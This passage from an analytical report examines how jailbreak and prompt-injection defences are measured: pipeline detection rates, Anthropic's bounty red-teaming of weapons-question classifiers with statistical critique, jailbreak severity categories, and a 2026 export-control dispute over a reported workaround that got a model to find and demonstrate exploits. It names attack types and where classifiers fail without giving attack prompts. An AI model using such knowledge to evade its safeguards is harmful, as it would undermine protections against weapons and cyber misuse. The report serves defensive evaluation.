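Munirathinam concludes that the pipeline handles some kinds of attack better than others. The second test's own results support this better than the comparison between the two tests. The pipeline caught all 18 injections that tried to steal data, misuse tools or give the model a new role, but only 4 of the 12 that tried to override or extract the model's instructions. When run alone, the style detector caught none of the 30 injections but flagged two clean documents, the same number as the whole pipeline. Removing it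 would probably have eliminated the false alarms on this sample without letting more attacks through.

### Anthropic's red-teaming protocol

Red-teaming means hiring or inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues used it to compare four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and tried to find one jailbreak that worked on all of them. Anthropic paid them according to how many questions they got answered, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round.

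Language models graded the answers. For each question, the researchers collected answers from a model without safeguards and used them to produce a rubric, a list of the key information a useful answer would contain. The graders then checked how many of these items each tester's answer included. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers passed on more than five of the eight questions.

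Grading answers against those of an unguarded model keeps testers from getting credit for vague or useless ones. But because a rubric counts the items in an answer, two answers that are missing different items can get the same score, even if one of those items would matter more to someone trying to use the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The last column of the table was calculated for this report and does not appear in their paper.

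| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% Poisson interval (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

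Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system. Its rate is a little over a quarter of the first system's, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability.

### How much the counts establish

The Poisson distribution describes how often rare, independent events occur. If a system's true rate would produce λ vulnerabilities on average in a test of a given size, the chance of finding exactly n is

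P(n) = λⁿe^(−λ) / n!

At the lower end of the 95% interval for λ, the chance of finding at least as many vulnerabilities as the testers did is 2.5%, and at the upper end, the chance of finding that many or fewer is 2.5%. The interval is 6.9 to 22.2 for 13 vulnerabilities and 0.025 to 5.6 for one. Dividing these limits by the number of queries in thousands gives the intervals in the table.

All four intervals overlap, but the systems could still differ, so the first and last are worth comparing directly. Together they had 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries, and the production system received 22% of those queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the production system would have at most one of the 14 by chance about 15% of the time, so the counts alone don't establish an improvement.

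Pooling the three later systems gives somewhat stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate checks. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the later ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. This somewhat supports reading whole exchanges, which all three later systems do. But grouping the systems after seeing their results makes it easier to find a difference, so the evidence is weaker than if Cunningham and colleagues had planned the comparison in advance.

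These calculations also assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently. But a tester who finds one good idea may submit several versions of it, and testers may learn from one another. The true uncertainty would then be larger than the intervals suggest. Even if the findings were independent and the production system kept the same rate, testers would have to send it about 1.6 million queries, eight times as many as they did, before its interval stopped overlapping the first system's.

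The questions and rewards also changed between rounds, along with the guarded model. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. Some of these changes probably made the testers more effective, which would have made the test harder for the later systems. But testers might not have bothered to submit narrower jailbreaks that would have earned a good reward under the old rules.

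Query counts are also hard to compare between systems. Anthropic counted only queries from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude anyone using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier puts more people over that limit, so more queries are counted and the rate falls. Testers of the later systems also no longer spent credits on each query, so they may have tried ideas more freely.

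Discovery times have a different problem, which is that minimum times are hard to compare between systems with different numbers of vulnerabilities. The production system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the longest minimum time for any system. But that minimum is a single time, whereas the minimum for a system with 13 vulnerabilities is the fastest of 13. The two-stage cascade's average was 33 hours, slightly longer than the production system's only result.

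The bounty also missed real weaknesses, such as the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found in the two-stage cascade. In 1,736 hours on the production system, testers found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. If such discoveries arrive at random, that result is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as one about every 580 hours. More skilled testers or better automated tools could find one sooner.

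Anthropic could compare the old and new classifiers more cleanly by testing each with the same model over the same period, assigning testers to them at random, and giving every tester the same questions, rewards and time. This would cost more than testing only the newest system, and some of the money would go toward finding weaknesses in a system the company plans to replace.

### What counts as defeat

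The same test can give very different results depending on what the tester counts as a success. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's separate checks, but only four jailbreaks that passed on all eight target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability found in the production system must have passed on six or seven, so it would not count under the stricter measure. Someone who cared about any single harmful answer would need to know how many jailbreaks passed on at least one question, which Cunningham and colleagues don't report.

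Which count matters depends on the harm. Universal jailbreaks matter most for weapons projects with many steps, but in cybersecurity, a single working exploit against an important program could do a lot of damage.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks of the company's cybersecurity safeguards into three kinds. Anthropic builds in what it calls a safety margin by setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A minor jailbreak gets one of these requests answered, or sometimes an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

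The safety margin makes attack success harder to measure. If a tester counts every answer an attacker gets to a request the classifier is meant to block, widening the margin adds easy successes that do little harm, so the safer system may score worse. If the tester ignores everything inside the margin, the result depends on where the developer says the margin ends. A better method would be to have people who don't know which requests the classifier blocks rate how harmful each target is before the test.

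### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, these distinctions became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

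Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, which had been used to identify a few minor, already known software flaws. Testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a model, because that standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

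The government publicly gave a different kind of reason, one that doesn't depend on whether a jailbreak was narrow or universal. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

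Other accounts make the jailbreak sound more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. The article also says Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic disputes this.

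Anthropic's first statement said only that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Its fuller account, on 30 June, said that the model had identified several and had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that some outside experts also thought nobody had shown access to the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials.

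The comparison with other models is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker little new help. It doesn't show that the classifiers worked, since Anthropic acknowledges that they were set to block this behaviour. It also doesn't show how much an attacker could get by using the technique. A tester would have to try the technique on a range of clearly harmful tasks and compare the results with those of the model without its safeguards. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos 5, but gives no results from such a test.

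The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is also harder to check for Fable 5 than for the weapons bounty, where testers had eight fixed questions and a passing score. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 as one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but doesn't say how many tasks or how much detail that requires.

The order in which access returned suggests that the government cared a lot about who would use the models. On 26 June, it allowed a specified list of organisations to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had considered the risk of diversion and found appropriate safeguards in place. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other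 things, to look for security risks and address them proactively.

### Grading severity

Anthropic is now drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much capability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
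- how easily someone else could obtain it

This would separate how many tasks a jailbreak works on from how much it helps attackers do harm, two questions that people arguing over "narrow" and "universal" jailbreaks tend to merge. A jailbreak that works on only one task could still be severe if that task is very harmful and no other tool can do it, while a universal jailbreak of a weak model might give attackers almost nothing new.

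The scores would change over time, though. Publishing a jailbreak makes it easier to obtain, so its severity can rise suddenly while the pipeline stays the same. The first score would fall as other models improve, even if the absolute harm an attacker could do didn't fall. Testers comparing two pipelines should therefore record the original results as well as the severity score. The June proposal also doesn't yet include a rule for which combination of scores would justify withdrawing a model, which was the point in dispute.

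Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Because the classifier was trained to stop that technique, this result doesn't show how it would do against someone who changed the technique in response. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, so some of the improvement may have come from making the system stricter. Anthropic doesn't say how many more it flags.
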